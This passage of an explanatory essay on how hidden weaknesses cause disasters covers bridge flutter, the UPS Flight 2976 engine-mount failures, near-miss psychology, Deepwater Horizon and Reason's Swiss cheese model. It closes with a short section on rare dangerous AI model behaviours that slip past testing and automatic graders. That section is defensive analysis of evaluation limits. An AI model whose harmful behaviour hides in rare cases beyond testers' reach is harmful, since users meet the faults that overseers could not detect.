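A scale model can reveal a new effect before anyone builds the full-size structure, if it reproduces the right proportions. To test for flutter, engineers have to match the ratio of the wind speed to the product of the deck's width and the number of twists per second. At Tacoma this ratio was about 8. A model a fiftieth of the size that twists four times a second would reach the same ratio in a wind of about 7.5 metres per second, which a wind tunnel can easily produce. The shape, damping and relative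 mass must match too. According to the American Physical Society, the engineer F. B. Farquharson had seen twisting in his early models of the Tacoma bridge. A small model of the Millennium Bridge would have been less useful without walkers on it, and Arup's engineers decided that only crowds on the real deck could replicate the conditions properly.

Engineers can also write down where a method stops being reliable, and why. Low and Burnton say their value for k comes from tests at 0.48 to 1.03 swings a second, and that using it outside this range is provisional. A British standard sets the upper limit for this kind of swaying at 1.5 swings a second, but they say they know of no basis for that figure. Without knowing the basis for a limit, a designer cannot tell whether it applies to a new bridge.

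The people who run a bridge also need to know its limits. Low and Burnton report that the designers of a cycle bridge in Amsterdam allowed for only one person per two square metres, because they did not expect crowds. Anyone planning a festival there would need to know this. The Clifton Suspension Bridge now closes at peak times during Bristol's balloon festival. At the Millennium Bridge, Arup instead widened the safe range by adding enough dampers for two people per square metre. That is more than the 1.3 to 1.5 seen on opening day, and at that density people can no longer walk freely. The bridge reopened in February 2002.

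Engineers who have to go beyond earlier experience can do it in small steps and measure after each one. This works well when the effect grows gradually, as the stress from a beam's own weight does with each added metre. It is less reliable when there is a threshold. Arup's engineers warn that a bridge's good record below the critical number of people does not show how it will behave above that number.

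Engineers can predict the threshold if they measure the right quantity. In the table of walkers, the damping falls by 150 with each person. An engineer who measured how quickly the sway died away with no walkers and again with 100 could draw a straight line through the two results and predict trouble at 195. Measuring only how far the deck moved would give much less warning. At Singapore's Changi Airport, calculations for a new 140-metre footbridge predicted excessive vibration, so engineers sent volunteers onto it a few at a time. *Long span steel pedestrian bridge at Singapore Changi Airport* reports that with all 150 walking, the sway grew steadily for several minutes. Even then, the sway was only about a tenth of the largest seen in London.

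Even a test beyond the threshold can miss the problem. Low and Burnton report that the Millennium Bridge did not always start to sway as soon as the crowd exceeded the critical number, as if it needed a small push, perhaps from the wind. A short test on a calm day might therefore reveal no problem. Engineers also have to know which motion to measure. At Tacoma the deck had moved up and down for months, but the twisting that destroyed it was a different motion with its own damping. Measurements of the vertical motion alone might not have shown how close the deck was to twisting.

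## Why are warnings seen and then explained away?

The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge moved visibly for months before it collapsed. Many defects give warning signs like this, which the people responsible notice, record and judge harmless. The missing condition in these cases is a response to the warning. The best-known account is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger. She called the process the normalization of deviance, because engineers gradually accepted unexpected damage as a normal part of flying.

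In 2025, a cargo jet lost an engine. The part that broke had already broken at least ten times on other aircraft of the same type.

### UPS Flight 2976

On 4 November 2025, UPS Flight 2976 was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, for Honolulu when its left engine tore away from the wing. The aircraft, a three-engined MD-11 freighter, climbed to about 30 feet (9 metres) and crashed into an industrial area. The crash killed 15 people: the three pilots and 12 people on the ground, one of whom died 51 days later, according to NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*.

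Each wing engine on an MD-11 hangs from a strut called a pylon. At the back of the pylon, two side-by-side lugs (plates with a hole through them) hold a ball joint, which a bolt fastens to the wing. The ball sits inside a steel collar called a race, which had a grease groove around the inside. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, fatigue cracks had started all around the edge of this groove. They had grown across about 75% of the fracture surface before the rest broke, splitting the race into two rings.

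A broken race changes how the two lugs share the load. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that fatigue cracks also grew in the lugs, and that both broke just after the pilots raised the nose, when the pull was greatest.

Aircraft makers have to plan for cracks in "principal structural elements", the parts whose failure could destroy the aircraft. The MD-11's lugs were classified as principal structural elements, but the bearing was not. An FAA witness, quoted in AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*, told a hearing in May 2026 that the bearing should have been classified as one, because a broken bearing could shorten the fatigue life of the lugs.

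Investigators told the same hearing about ten earlier cases of broken races. Aviation Week gives details of most of them:

| Date | What mechanics found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A race broken in half and a bent lug | Boeing advised replacing the bearing at once and the lug assembly later. Investigators found no sign of a formal safety review. |
| August 2007 | A broken race on a FedEx aircraft | FedEx told the FAA. Boeing approved the repair, apparently without knowing that the old bearing had broken. |
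| September 2007 | A broken race and a cracked lug after 6,058 flights | Boeing reviewed the case and called it "not a safety issue". |
| 2008 to early 2009 | Three more bearing problems, one with a deformed lug | Boeing added one of them, on a UPS aircraft, to the 2007 case. |
| 2020 to 2022 | Three more broken races | The last, on a FedEx aircraft, reached neither Boeing nor the FAA. |

Seven of the ten cases reached Boeing and four reached the FAA, but only two reached both.

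Boeing had bought the MD-11's designer, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. Boeing told the FAA that a broken bearing would not make the lug joint fail, and that if one lug did fail, the other would hold. It also said that mechanics looked at the mount every 30 months and would find any problem.

This reasoning had weaknesses. Boeing calculated "practically no growth" in lug cracks, yet the lug crack in the September 2007 case was so large that Boeing recommended replacing the whole assembly. The second lug was a backup for the first, but one broken race could damage both, a common-cause failure. The 30-month interval came from alternating two kinds of visual inspection, each done every 60 months. UPS did each every 72 months, and AVweb reports that mechanics last completed them on this aircraft in 2021, four years before the crash.

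Boeing sent airlines a service letter about the bearings in May 2008 and another version in February 2011. Manufacturers normally use service letters for routine information. In the 2011 version, Boeing reported four broken races on three aircraft and judged that such a break "would not result in a safety of flight condition". It also described a new bearing without the groove, but airlines could still replace worn-out bearings with the old kind. Boeing did not mention damage to the lugs in either version.

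In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to postpone a more thorough inspection of the lugs and other parts from 19,900 flights to 29,260. Boeing supported the request with fatigue calculations from the aircraft's certification, and the FAA approved it. The aircraft that crashed had made 21,043 flights, so this inspection would already have been due under the old limit.

### What UPS, Boeing and the FAA say

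UPS argues that it followed every required maintenance programme and relied on Boeing's judgement. In its submission to the NTSB, summarised in Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026), UPS points out that Boeing added a new bearing check to the maintenance manual but not to the planning document airlines use to schedule maintenance. Mechanics therefore had instructions for the check but no set date for doing it. UPS adds that a bearing can break without visibly moving, so the check might have found nothing.

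Boeing replies that it judged the problem on the information it had in 2008, recommended better inspections, and that airlines are responsible for their own maintenance programmes. But at the hearing, Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged that they had misunderstood the danger, according to WTOP News' *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (2026). Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, said the cracked lug of September 2007 had never entered the formal review process, and the verdict "might very well have been different" if it had. David Springer, a senior engineering director at UPS, made a similar point about the service letters.

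Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA investigator, thinks Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the company that inspected the aircraft share the blame. He also told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*A part that broke on a UPS plane that crashed in Kentucky*, 2026) that McDonnell Douglas had issued a bulletin in 1980 calling failures of this kind of race a "safety of flight condition". If he is right, McDonnell Douglas, the designer, had once reached the opposite conclusion from Boeing's.

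The NTSB has not yet given its own conclusions. LEX 18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15* reports that the investigation was still open on the first anniversary. WTOP News said in July that the final report might come in late 2026 or early 2027.

### Why a lucky escape feels like a success

Each of the ten earlier breaks was a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments on what people learn from such events.

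In one experiment, NASA staff, space contractors and students judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft because time was short. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the endings differed. In one, the mission went smoothly. In another, a design flaw caused trouble after launch, and the spacecraft kept working only because of how the sun happened to be aligned with it. In a third, the same trouble occurred and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission.

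Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen describe another experiment in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Harvard Business Review, 2011). Participants were in charge of a simulated Mars rover and learned that there was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, which would have a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. The researchers told half of them that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three quarters of this group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

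Sound reasoning could explain part of that gap. A rover with a 40% chance of failing in each storm would survive three storms only about 22% of the time, so surviving all three is some reason to doubt the 40% figure. But the researchers had given that figure as a fact, and participants who accepted it had no reason to feel safer.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Their paper, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions. People took more precautions when the scenario made it plain that disaster had almost happened, for example because a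 tree had crushed a neighbour's car.

The participants made these choices on paper and would not lose a house or a rover, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in an engineering office. They still suggest that Boeing's service letters left out the most useful detail, the bent and cracked lugs, which were the equivalent of the neighbour's car. An engineer at UPS who read about four broken races and no other damage could easily take them as proof that the mount was robust.

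### What ten safe outcomes prove

A run of safe outcomes is real evidence of safety, and how strong it is depends on what the alternatives are. Suppose an engineer thinks that a certain kind of event has either a 1% or a 20% chance of ending in disaster, and considers the two equally likely. The event then happens n times without disaster. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the 1% view is right becomes:

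0.99ⁿ / (0.99ⁿ + 0.80ⁿ)

After ten safe outcomes, this is 0.904 / (0.904 + 0.107), or about 89%.

| Safe outcomes | Probability that the 1% view is right | Chance of disaster next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 55% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 74% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 89% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 99% | 1.3% |

The engineer is right to be reassured, provided the chance of disaster is the same every time. Even so, a 3% chance is far too high for an airliner.

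Now suppose instead that the alternative to a constant 1% risk is growing damage, with a chance of disaster that starts at 0.01% and doubles with each event. That chance is still only about 5% at the tenth event, so a system with growing damage would survive all ten about 90% of the time, as would one with a constant 1% risk. Ten safe outcomes therefore leave the engineer almost exactly at the even odds she started with between the two views. But the chance of disaster, averaged over both views, has risen from 0.5% at the first event to 5.6% at the eleventh.

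The MD-11 engine mount was closer to the second case, because once a race broke, the lugs could keep cracking with every flight. The section on slow damage explains why such cracks speed up. In the ten earlier cases, somebody found the broken race before the lugs gave way. Those cases suggested that mechanics could catch a break in time, but gave little evidence of what would happen if nobody did.

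Ten safe outcomes are also weak evidence. Even if every break carried the same risk, the chance of disaster could still be as high as 26% per break at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. The ten were also only the breaks that someone had noticed. When UPS inspected its remaining 26 MD-11s after the crash, it found broken races on three.

### The Deepwater Horizon pressure test

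The reassuring explanation lasted for years on the MD-11, while a similar one lasted about two hours on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico.

On 20 April 2010, the crew was preparing to leave a well it had just sealed with cement. To test the seal, the crew lowered the pressure inside the well below that of the oil and gas outside. If the cement was sound, the pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero after the crew released it. Instead, it rose again after each of several releases, finally reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch.

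According to surviving witnesses, a member of the drilling crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up pressed on a rubber seal and passed its pressure down into the well. The crew then repeated the test on the kill line, a narrower pipe into the same well. Nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes, and the crew and BP's supervisors on the rig accepted the test as a pass. That evening, oil and gas rose up the well and exploded, killing 11 people.

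The presidential commission that investigated the disaster reported in 2011 that every industry expert it met had rejected the bladder theory. Two pipes connected to the same well should have shown the same pressure. The difference needed an explanation, but the crew trusted the reading that let the work continue. A blockage in the kill line could have produced the zero reading, and the crew could have checked for one before continuing.

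### Do warnings look clear only in hindsight?

Warnings are easy to pick out once you know how the story ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave groups of people a description of a little-known 19th-century war and told each group a different ending. Each group tended to think its own ending had been likely from the start, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. People who read about four broken races after seeing a video of the Louisville crash have the same problem.

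The engineers who first received those reports saw them among thousands of others. An FAA manager told the hearing that Boeing submits about 4,000 safety reports a year. About half concern potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 of those lead to an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or fix something. The other 95% to 97.5% do not. Some of these are presumably real problems that Boeing fixes in another way, but an engineer who expects a typical report to be minor will usually be right.

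Treating every report as an emergency would not work either. Suppose 75 of 2,000 reports describe real dangers. A reviewer who recognises 90% of those and wrongly raises the alarm over 10% of the rest will raise about 260 alarms, roughly three quarters of them false. After a few months, colleagues may stop taking the alarms seriously.

The objection is a good reason not to condemn a company for one wrong verdict. If Boeing closed 1,900 cases a year as harmless and was right about 99.9% of them, it would still make about two mistakes a year. But the objection is a weaker defence when checking costs little compared with the possible loss. Suppose a lost aircraft costs $300 million, leaving aside the value of the lives, and an inspection that would prevent the loss costs $100,000. The inspection is then worth paying for if the chance of a crash without it is more than 1 in 3,000. Ten safe outcomes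 are far too few to show that the chance is lower than that.

The warning on the Deepwater Horizon also took little hindsight to recognize. The crew was running a test only to find out whether the well's seal held, and they knew beforehand what result a sound seal would give. A pressure of 1,400 pounds per square inch therefore meant that the test had failed, whether or not an explosion followed.

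### How to tell a bad judgement from bad luck

The outcome alone is weak evidence about the quality of a judgement. A good decision can end badly, and usually nothing would have gone wrong for the rover drivers who ignored a 38% risk. Records from the time are much better evidence, because they show what people knew and why they were not worried, but Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 case. Scott Hirsch, a senior director there, told the hearing that he could not explain why his predecessors had sent only some of the cases for formal review, and that today all of them would go.

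The surviving records are more damaging to Boeing than to UPS. Boeing knew in 2007 that a lug had cracked on an aircraft with a broken race. It could have tested how many load cycles a lug with a broken race would survive, but nothing made public at the hearing suggests that anyone did. UPS knew that one of its own bearings had failed and that Boeing recommended looking for others, so it had some reason to add the check. But nobody had told it about the lugs, and it had a written assurance from the manufacturer. The NTSB's final report may change this assessment, especially if it shows what else each company knew.

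A blind review would test the judgement more fairly. Someone could take the bearing file as it stood in February 2011, mix it with 50 old files on other faults that never led to an accident, remove the names, and ask experienced engineers which faults needed urgent work. If most of them picked the bearing, Boeing missed something its engineers should have seen. If they ranked it in the middle, the signs were not clear enough at the time, and blaming the people who read them would do little to prevent the next accident. The reviewers would need everything Boeing knew in February 2011, including the lug damage, because a file containing only the service letter would test UPS's judgement instead.

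It also matters whether people count each similar event as new evidence. Boeing treated the later UPS case as an extension of the 2007 one, so the later case did not count as a new reason to doubt the first verdict. Under current rules, similar events can each open a separate case, and several cases can prompt the FAA to investigate the problem itself. Bearings on MD-11s still flying must now be replaced every 4,000 flights, about two thirds of the age at which mechanics found the cracked lug in 2007.

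## How do organisations create hidden weaknesses?

Only two of the ten earlier bearing failures on the MD-11 were reported to both Boeing and the FAA. This was an unintended result of rules and habits about who reports what to whom. Budgets, staffing levels and written procedures can have similar faults. Inspectors rarely look for these faults, and a single one can weaken several safeguards at once.

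### Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into British accidents and disasters over an 11-year period. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) he argued that a disaster begins long before the day people die. *Barry Turner* (2023), a study of his work and influence, sets out the stages he described:

1. People share beliefs about which hazards exist and take precautions against those.
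2. In the incubation period, events that contradict these beliefs accumulate, and nobody notices or understands them.
3. A precipitating event exposes a gap in defences that people had thought secure.
4. The disaster itself follows at once.
5. Rescuers and managers hastily revise their view of what was dangerous.
6. An inquiry leads to new beliefs and new precautions.

In the years before a fire at an imaginary hotel, the manager is so busy with false alarms from the kitchen that he overlooks a blocked staircase. A guest complains about the staircase and gets a polite letter. The alarm company knows that a smoke detector on the third floor is dead, but the manager does not. Staff wedge the fire doors open for their trolleys, breaking a rule that everyone has stopped noticing. On the night of the fire, the receptionist smells smoke and assumes somebody has burned toast.

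Turner argues that such weaknesses can go unnoticed when a "decoy" problem distracts people from a bigger one, outsiders' complaints are disregarded, information is scattered, people break outdated rules without comment, or people are reluctant to fear the worst.

He also thought that a large disaster needs time, resources and organisation, so random events alone were very unlikely to produce one. A hierarchy carries out a mistaken instruction as efficiently as a correct one. If the head office of a hotel chain prints the wrong evacuation route in its manual, every hotel will teach it.

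### Active failures and latent conditions

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, began studying human error after a mistake of his own in the early 1970s. While he was making tea with a hungry cat howling nearby, he put cat food in the teapot. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of his accident models, he realised that the slip was not random, because he had mixed up two similar tasks. After the disasters of the 1980s, he began studying the organisations in which people make mistakes.

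*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) distinguishes two ways in which people cause accidents. Active failures are errors and rule violations that have an immediate bad effect, and are usually committed by front-line staff such as pilots, control room operators and ships' crews. Latent failures are decisions or actions that may do no harm for a long time, until they combine with other factors and breach the system's defences. They are mostly made by people far from the accident, such as designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance staff.

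Reason compared latent failures to germs that a healthy person carries without falling ill, and called them "resident pathogens". Every system has some, and the more it has, the more likely an accident becomes. People high in an organisation have more opportunity to create them. Nobody can foresee every local event that might set off an accident, but he argued that people with enough access and knowledge can find the latent failures beforehand.

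Even well-run organisations create hidden weaknesses, partly because managers get much clearer feedback about production than about safety. Suppose a manager cuts maintenance, which raises the risk of a major accident from 1% to 2% a year. The savings appear in the next accounts, but the chance of going five years without a major accident falls only from 95% to 90%, so the manager will probably leave the job believing that the cut did no harm.

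Reason wanted safety staff to correct the general weakness instead of each unsafe act it causes. Poor training might lead one technician to misread a gauge and another to open the wrong valve. A warning label on the valve would prevent only the second mistake, while better training might prevent both, and others nobody has thought of.

Reason's main figures came from the US nuclear industry. An industry institute had listed 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. Reason concluded that people had created at least 92% of the causes, but that operators had started only about 8%. He appears to have reached the 8% by counting only failures to follow procedures. If we also count miscommunication and lack of knowledge or training, the operators' share rises to about 21%. Most of the causes still lie elsewhere, but the exact split depends on who classifies them.

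Reason later replaced "latent failures" with "latent conditions", on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. A decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. For example, a ferry company may have good reasons to close one of its two repair yards, even though its ships will then wait longer for spare parts.

### How the Swiss cheese picture developed

Wreathall also helped invent the picture that made the theory famous. One evening in 1987, he and Reason were in a pub discussing the book Reason was writing about human error. Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes on a napkin, and Reason added the holes. The idea for the planes came largely from defence in depth, the use of many layers of protection in nuclear plants.

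In the 1990 version, the five planes stood for decision makers, line managers, the conditions in which people work, the work itself, and the defences. Rob Lee, the head of Australia's air safety investigators, suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. Reason used it in a simplified drawing for doctors in the British Medical Journal in 2000. Each slice was a barrier, each hole was a weakness, and an accident happened when the holes lined up.

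People remember the Swiss cheese drawing better than they understand it. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed health professionals who felt comfortable with the model. Of these, 72% knew that a slice could represent a barrier that protects patients, but only 33% said that a hole could represent a latent error. Larouzee and Le Coze add that most respondents thought mending a hole would make the system safer, but few thought adding a barrier would.

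### The Zeebrugge ferry, layer by layer

On 6 March 1987, the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured in and the ship capsized. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* gives the death toll as 193, five more than the official investigation could confirm that year.

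Reason used the disaster as one of his examples. The table sorts the findings into his five planes, based on his account, the UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise* and the Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'*.

| Layer | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Decision makers | The judge, Barry Sheen, found a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company's management. |
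| Line managers | The company's standing orders did not mention opening or closing the doors. |
| Working conditions | The crew was overworked and short of people, and managers pressed it to keep to a tight schedule. |
| The work itself | The assistant bosun, who should have closed the doors, was asleep. The chief officer reported nothing to the captain, and the captain did not check. |
| Defences | The captain could leave port without anyone confirming that the doors were shut. |

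The local trigger was that the Herald was sitting low at the bow, because the tide was unusually high and the dock did not suit the ship. This may help explain why it capsized when other ships had not. The company's ferries had left port with bow or stern doors open at least five times before. Managers heard about some of these sailings, but the captains of the other ferries did not. Five safe sailings were even weaker evidence of safety than the ten safe outcomes on the MD-11.

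The captain said that he was using the same system as all the ship's previous captains, and that the company's senior captain had approved it. His failure to check that the doors were shut was an active failure, but it was also normal practice in the company. Disciplining him would not have changed what the next captain did, whereas a rule that no ship could leave until someone reported its doors shut would have applied to the whole fleet.

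Reason wrote that the inquiry saw the crew as inheritors of the company's defects rather than the main instigators of the disaster. This plays down Sheen's finding that the captain, the first officer and the assistant bosun were also partly responsible.

### How often do the holes line up?

Take a system with four layers of protection, each of which is out of action 10% of the time. If the layers fail independently, all four are open at once for this share of the time:

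0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or once in 10,000

Now add a shared condition, such as a shortage of staff, that is present 10% of the time. While it lasts, each layer is open half the time. To keep each layer's average at 10%, the layer must be open less often at other times, for a share q:

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × q = 0.1, which gives q ≈ 0.0556

The chance that all four layers are open is then:

0.1 × 0.5⁴ + 0.9 × 0.0556⁴ ≈ 0.00626, or once in 160

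This is about 63 times the first figure, although each layer's record is unchanged. The shared condition is the organisational equivalent of a common-cause failure in pumps or engines.

| Number of layers | All open, if independent | All open, with the shared condition | Times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 1% | 2.8% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 13 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.63% | 63 |
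| 5 | 0.001% | 0.31% | 313 |

A fifth layer reduces the risk tenfold if the layers are independent, but only halves it with the shared condition. Managers could get almost the same benefit by halving the length of the staff shortage, without having another layer to maintain.

The numbers are invented, but Zeebrugge had a condition of this kind. An overworked crew in a hurry is more likely to leave the doors open and less likely to notice or ask about it.

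### Is the model too linear?

Leveson, whose work on the Therac-25 appears earlier, has called the Swiss cheese model another version of the domino model, which the American safety engineer H. W. Heinrich published in 1931. In Heinrich's model, a person's background leads to a personal fault, then an unsafe act, an accident and an injury, like a row of falling dominoes. Leveson adds that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers and treats an operator's unsafe act as the final event. In her own approach, accidents come from inadequate control of hazards, and there is no such thing as a root cause. Investigators who use this approach ask why the whole system of controls, from regulators to operators, did not prevent the loss.

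Two other safety researchers, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, raise related objections. Dekker argues that a static picture of separate layers encourages people to check each part and neglect how the whole system behaves. Hollnagel calls the model "complex linear". It covers the organisation as well as the operator, but in his view it still treats an accident as causes adding up along a line, and it encourages people to prevent accidents by strengthening barriers. He prefers models in which causes and effects act on each other. At Zeebrugge, for instance, a tight schedule might tire a crew, which then works more slowly and falls further behind.

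The sociologist Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that these critics have misread the model. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is enough to bring down the last, whereas in Reason's theory, if one barrier fails, the next will normally hold. Each failure is necessary for the accident, but none is enough to cause it alone. Hopkins also points out that no unsafe act by the crew contributed to either space shuttle disaster, and that the model allows for this.

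Dekker argues that looking back at accidents has doubtful value because the past does not fully determine the future. Hopkins answers that investigators don't need to predict the future, only to find something that would have prevented the accident and that somebody has the power to change. He accepts that hindsight distorts judgements of blame, but thinks it helps people who only want to learn, because it shows them what those involved could not see.

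Hopkins is right about the dominoes, although he wrote his essay for a volume in Reason's honour. In 1990, Reason had already described the causes of disasters as "each one necessary but singly insufficient". Leveson has a stronger case on independence. Hopkins admits in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent, but says that this is not the model's fault. However, the 2000 drawing shows no connections between the slices, so a manager could easily multiply the layers' failure rates as if they were independent and underestimate the risk by a factor of 63.

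Reason's earlier drawings are less misleading, because they trace the holes in several layers back to decisions by the same managers. Larouzee and Le Coze, who defend the model, say its critics have focused on the 2000 drawing and neglected the others. They also suggest that some of the criticism has commercial motives, since safety researchers sell competing methods to industry. Reason had a financial interest too, because he and Wreathall ran a consulting company, but these interests don't settle who is right about the barriers.

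### How far from the accident should investigators look?

An investigator can always look for an earlier cause. The assistant bosun was asleep because he was tired. He may have been tired because the company employed too few people, and it may have done so because its competitors did. Reason expected that investigators would find latent conditions behind almost any accident if they went back far enough.

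By 1997 he was concerned that "the pendulum may have swung too far" in the search for causes remote in time and place from the accident (quoted in Larouzee and Le Coze). Young, Shorrock and colleagues took up the point in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (2004), criticising a "tenacious and dogmatic search for latent conditions" in transport investigations. They warned that this search could become a witch-hunt, even when ordinary human error was the main cause.

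A condition found behind every accident may be just as common where no accident has happened. Suppose investigators find understaffing behind every ferry accident, but 80% of accident-free ferry companies are also understaffed. Learning that a company is understaffed then multiplies the odds that it has had an accident by only 1.25. If 10% of accident-free companies were understaffed, the odds would be multiplied by 10. Accident reports alone don't show how common understaffing is among accident-free companies. The American sociologist Charles Perrow likewise complained that investigators examine systems that failed and leave out similar ones that did not.

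Hopkins's remedy is to concentrate on causes that somebody can control. This rules out the tide and the economy but still leaves many causes, because a company can control its training, staffing, schedules, ship design and much else.

### Do investigators agree with each other?

If latent conditions are real features of an organisation, two trained people who read the same evidence should find roughly the same ones. Most research on whether they do concerns the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed from Reason's model for aviation. It has 19 categories on four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences.

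*Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, a review of 14 papers published between 2001 and 2014, found that most reported acceptable agreement, both between different people and when the same person classified the material again. Agreement was better when people had more training and kept closer to the original scheme. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) also judged the scheme reliable in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*. The researchers, who included Shappell and Wiegmann, asked 125 safety professionals who had attended a two-day course to classify 95 causes from real cases.

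This task was easier than a real investigation because Ergai and colleagues gave participants a list of causes to categorise. The participants did not have to decide which facts about the company had helped to cause the accident. Two investigators could agree that "too few crew members" is an organisational influence and still disagree about whether it contributed to a door being left open.

People have agreed less when using a more detailed version that the US Department of Defense uses. Those who applied it to two aviation mishaps agreed fairly well on which codes did not apply, but not on which ones did. High agreement on the codes that did not apply means little when the list is long. If two people each ticked five codes at random from a list of 100, they would give the same answer on about 90 of the codes, but they would share at least one tick only about a quarter of the time.

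### Does the theory predict accidents?

In 1990, Reason wrote that the pathogen metaphor would fail if people could identify latent failures only after a particular accident. To support his theory, researchers had to find general indicators of an organisation's health, measure them before accidents happened, and show that they were connected with accidents across many kinds of system.

In 2006 he gave a different account of the Swiss cheese model. He admitted that no decisive experiment could refute it, and said that he had never meant it to be a scientific model that could be tested in that way. This is a reasonable defence of a drawing that helps people to talk about accidents. But the theory still has to pass the test of 1990, because the advice to look for latent conditions before an accident is only useful if someone can tell the dangerous ones from the harmless ones.

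Hopkins's argument that prevention needs no prediction has a similar gap. He expects recommendations based on necessary causes to make similar accidents less likely, which is a prediction about accident rates, though not about a particular ship. A company that can afford to carry out only three of an inquiry's 20 recommendations has to judge which causes are likely to matter again.

The four-layer example shows why accidents are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. The staff shortage is present 99.9% of the time that all four layers are open, so investigators would find it behind almost every accident. But during a staff shortage, all four layers are open only 6% of the time, and an accident also needs a hazard to arrive at that moment. An auditor who predicted an accident whenever staff were short would usually be wrong, even though the shortage is dangerous.

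Reason also cites evidence beyond accident reports, from a 1983 study that compared safe and unsafe companies matched on other variables. The companies differed most in top managers' concern for safety, and next in whether they had a good system for collecting safety information. This supports his view that top managers' decisions matter, but the comparison cannot show whether the concern or the good safety record came first. Managers may have become more confident and attentive because their companies had few accidents.

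Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, instead studied organisations that almost never have disasters, including the US air traffic control system and two aircraft carriers. When one controller had too many aircraft on the screen, colleagues gathered round and silently pointed out dangers. The study included no organisations that had failed, so it cannot show whether they shared this seemingly valuable habit. An accident inquiry has the opposite problem, because it examines only failures.

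Inglis, Smithson and colleagues tested HFACS as a predictive tool for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau in 2010. They looked for links between its categories and suggested that an investigator who finds one factor could use these links to look for others. This may make investigations more thorough, but it doesn't predict which organisation will have an accident.

On this evidence, the theory describes accidents well but predicts them poorly. Its general claim, that organisations with more latent conditions have more accidents, is plausible but hasn't had the broad test that Reason asked for, which would be difficult to run. If a major accident happens once in 1,000 years at a typical site, researchers who audited 200 sites and followed them for five years would expect to see only one. So they would have to count smaller events instead, such as leaks or injuries, which may have different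 causes.

Without waiting for accidents, auditors could also check whether safeguards are out of action at the same time more often than their separate records suggest. In the four-layer example, 1,000 spot checks spread over several years would find a given pair of layers open together about 10 times if they were independent, and about 28 times if the staff shortage affected both. That difference would reveal a shared weakness even if nobody yet knew what it was.

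## Do trained AI models have faults that tests do not reach?

An auditor who checks a ferry company's safeguards may get a few hundred spot checks a year, whereas someone testing an AI model can easily send it 100,000 prompts. Even that may not be enough. Suppose a model has a dangerous behaviour that occurs once in 10 million prompts. The chance of seeing it at least once in n test prompts is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ

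| Test prompts | Chance of seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 10% |
| 10 million | 63% |
| 30 million | 95% |

In a service that answers a billion prompts a day, the same behaviour would occur about 100 times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions daily. By the 3/n rule, this service could answer 100,000 test prompts without a fault and still give almost 30,000 bad answers a day.

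Somebody also has to recognise the bad answer. If an automatic grader checks 30 million answers and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will produce about 3,000 false alarms and correctly flag perhaps three bad answers.

Post-training makes bad answers rarer, which protects users but also makes the remaining ones harder to find. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes post-training as pushing undesirable responses towards the tails of the model's output distribution. Littlewood and Strigini similarly found that each repair to ordinary software left faults that took longer to find.

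### Forecasting failures from a small test

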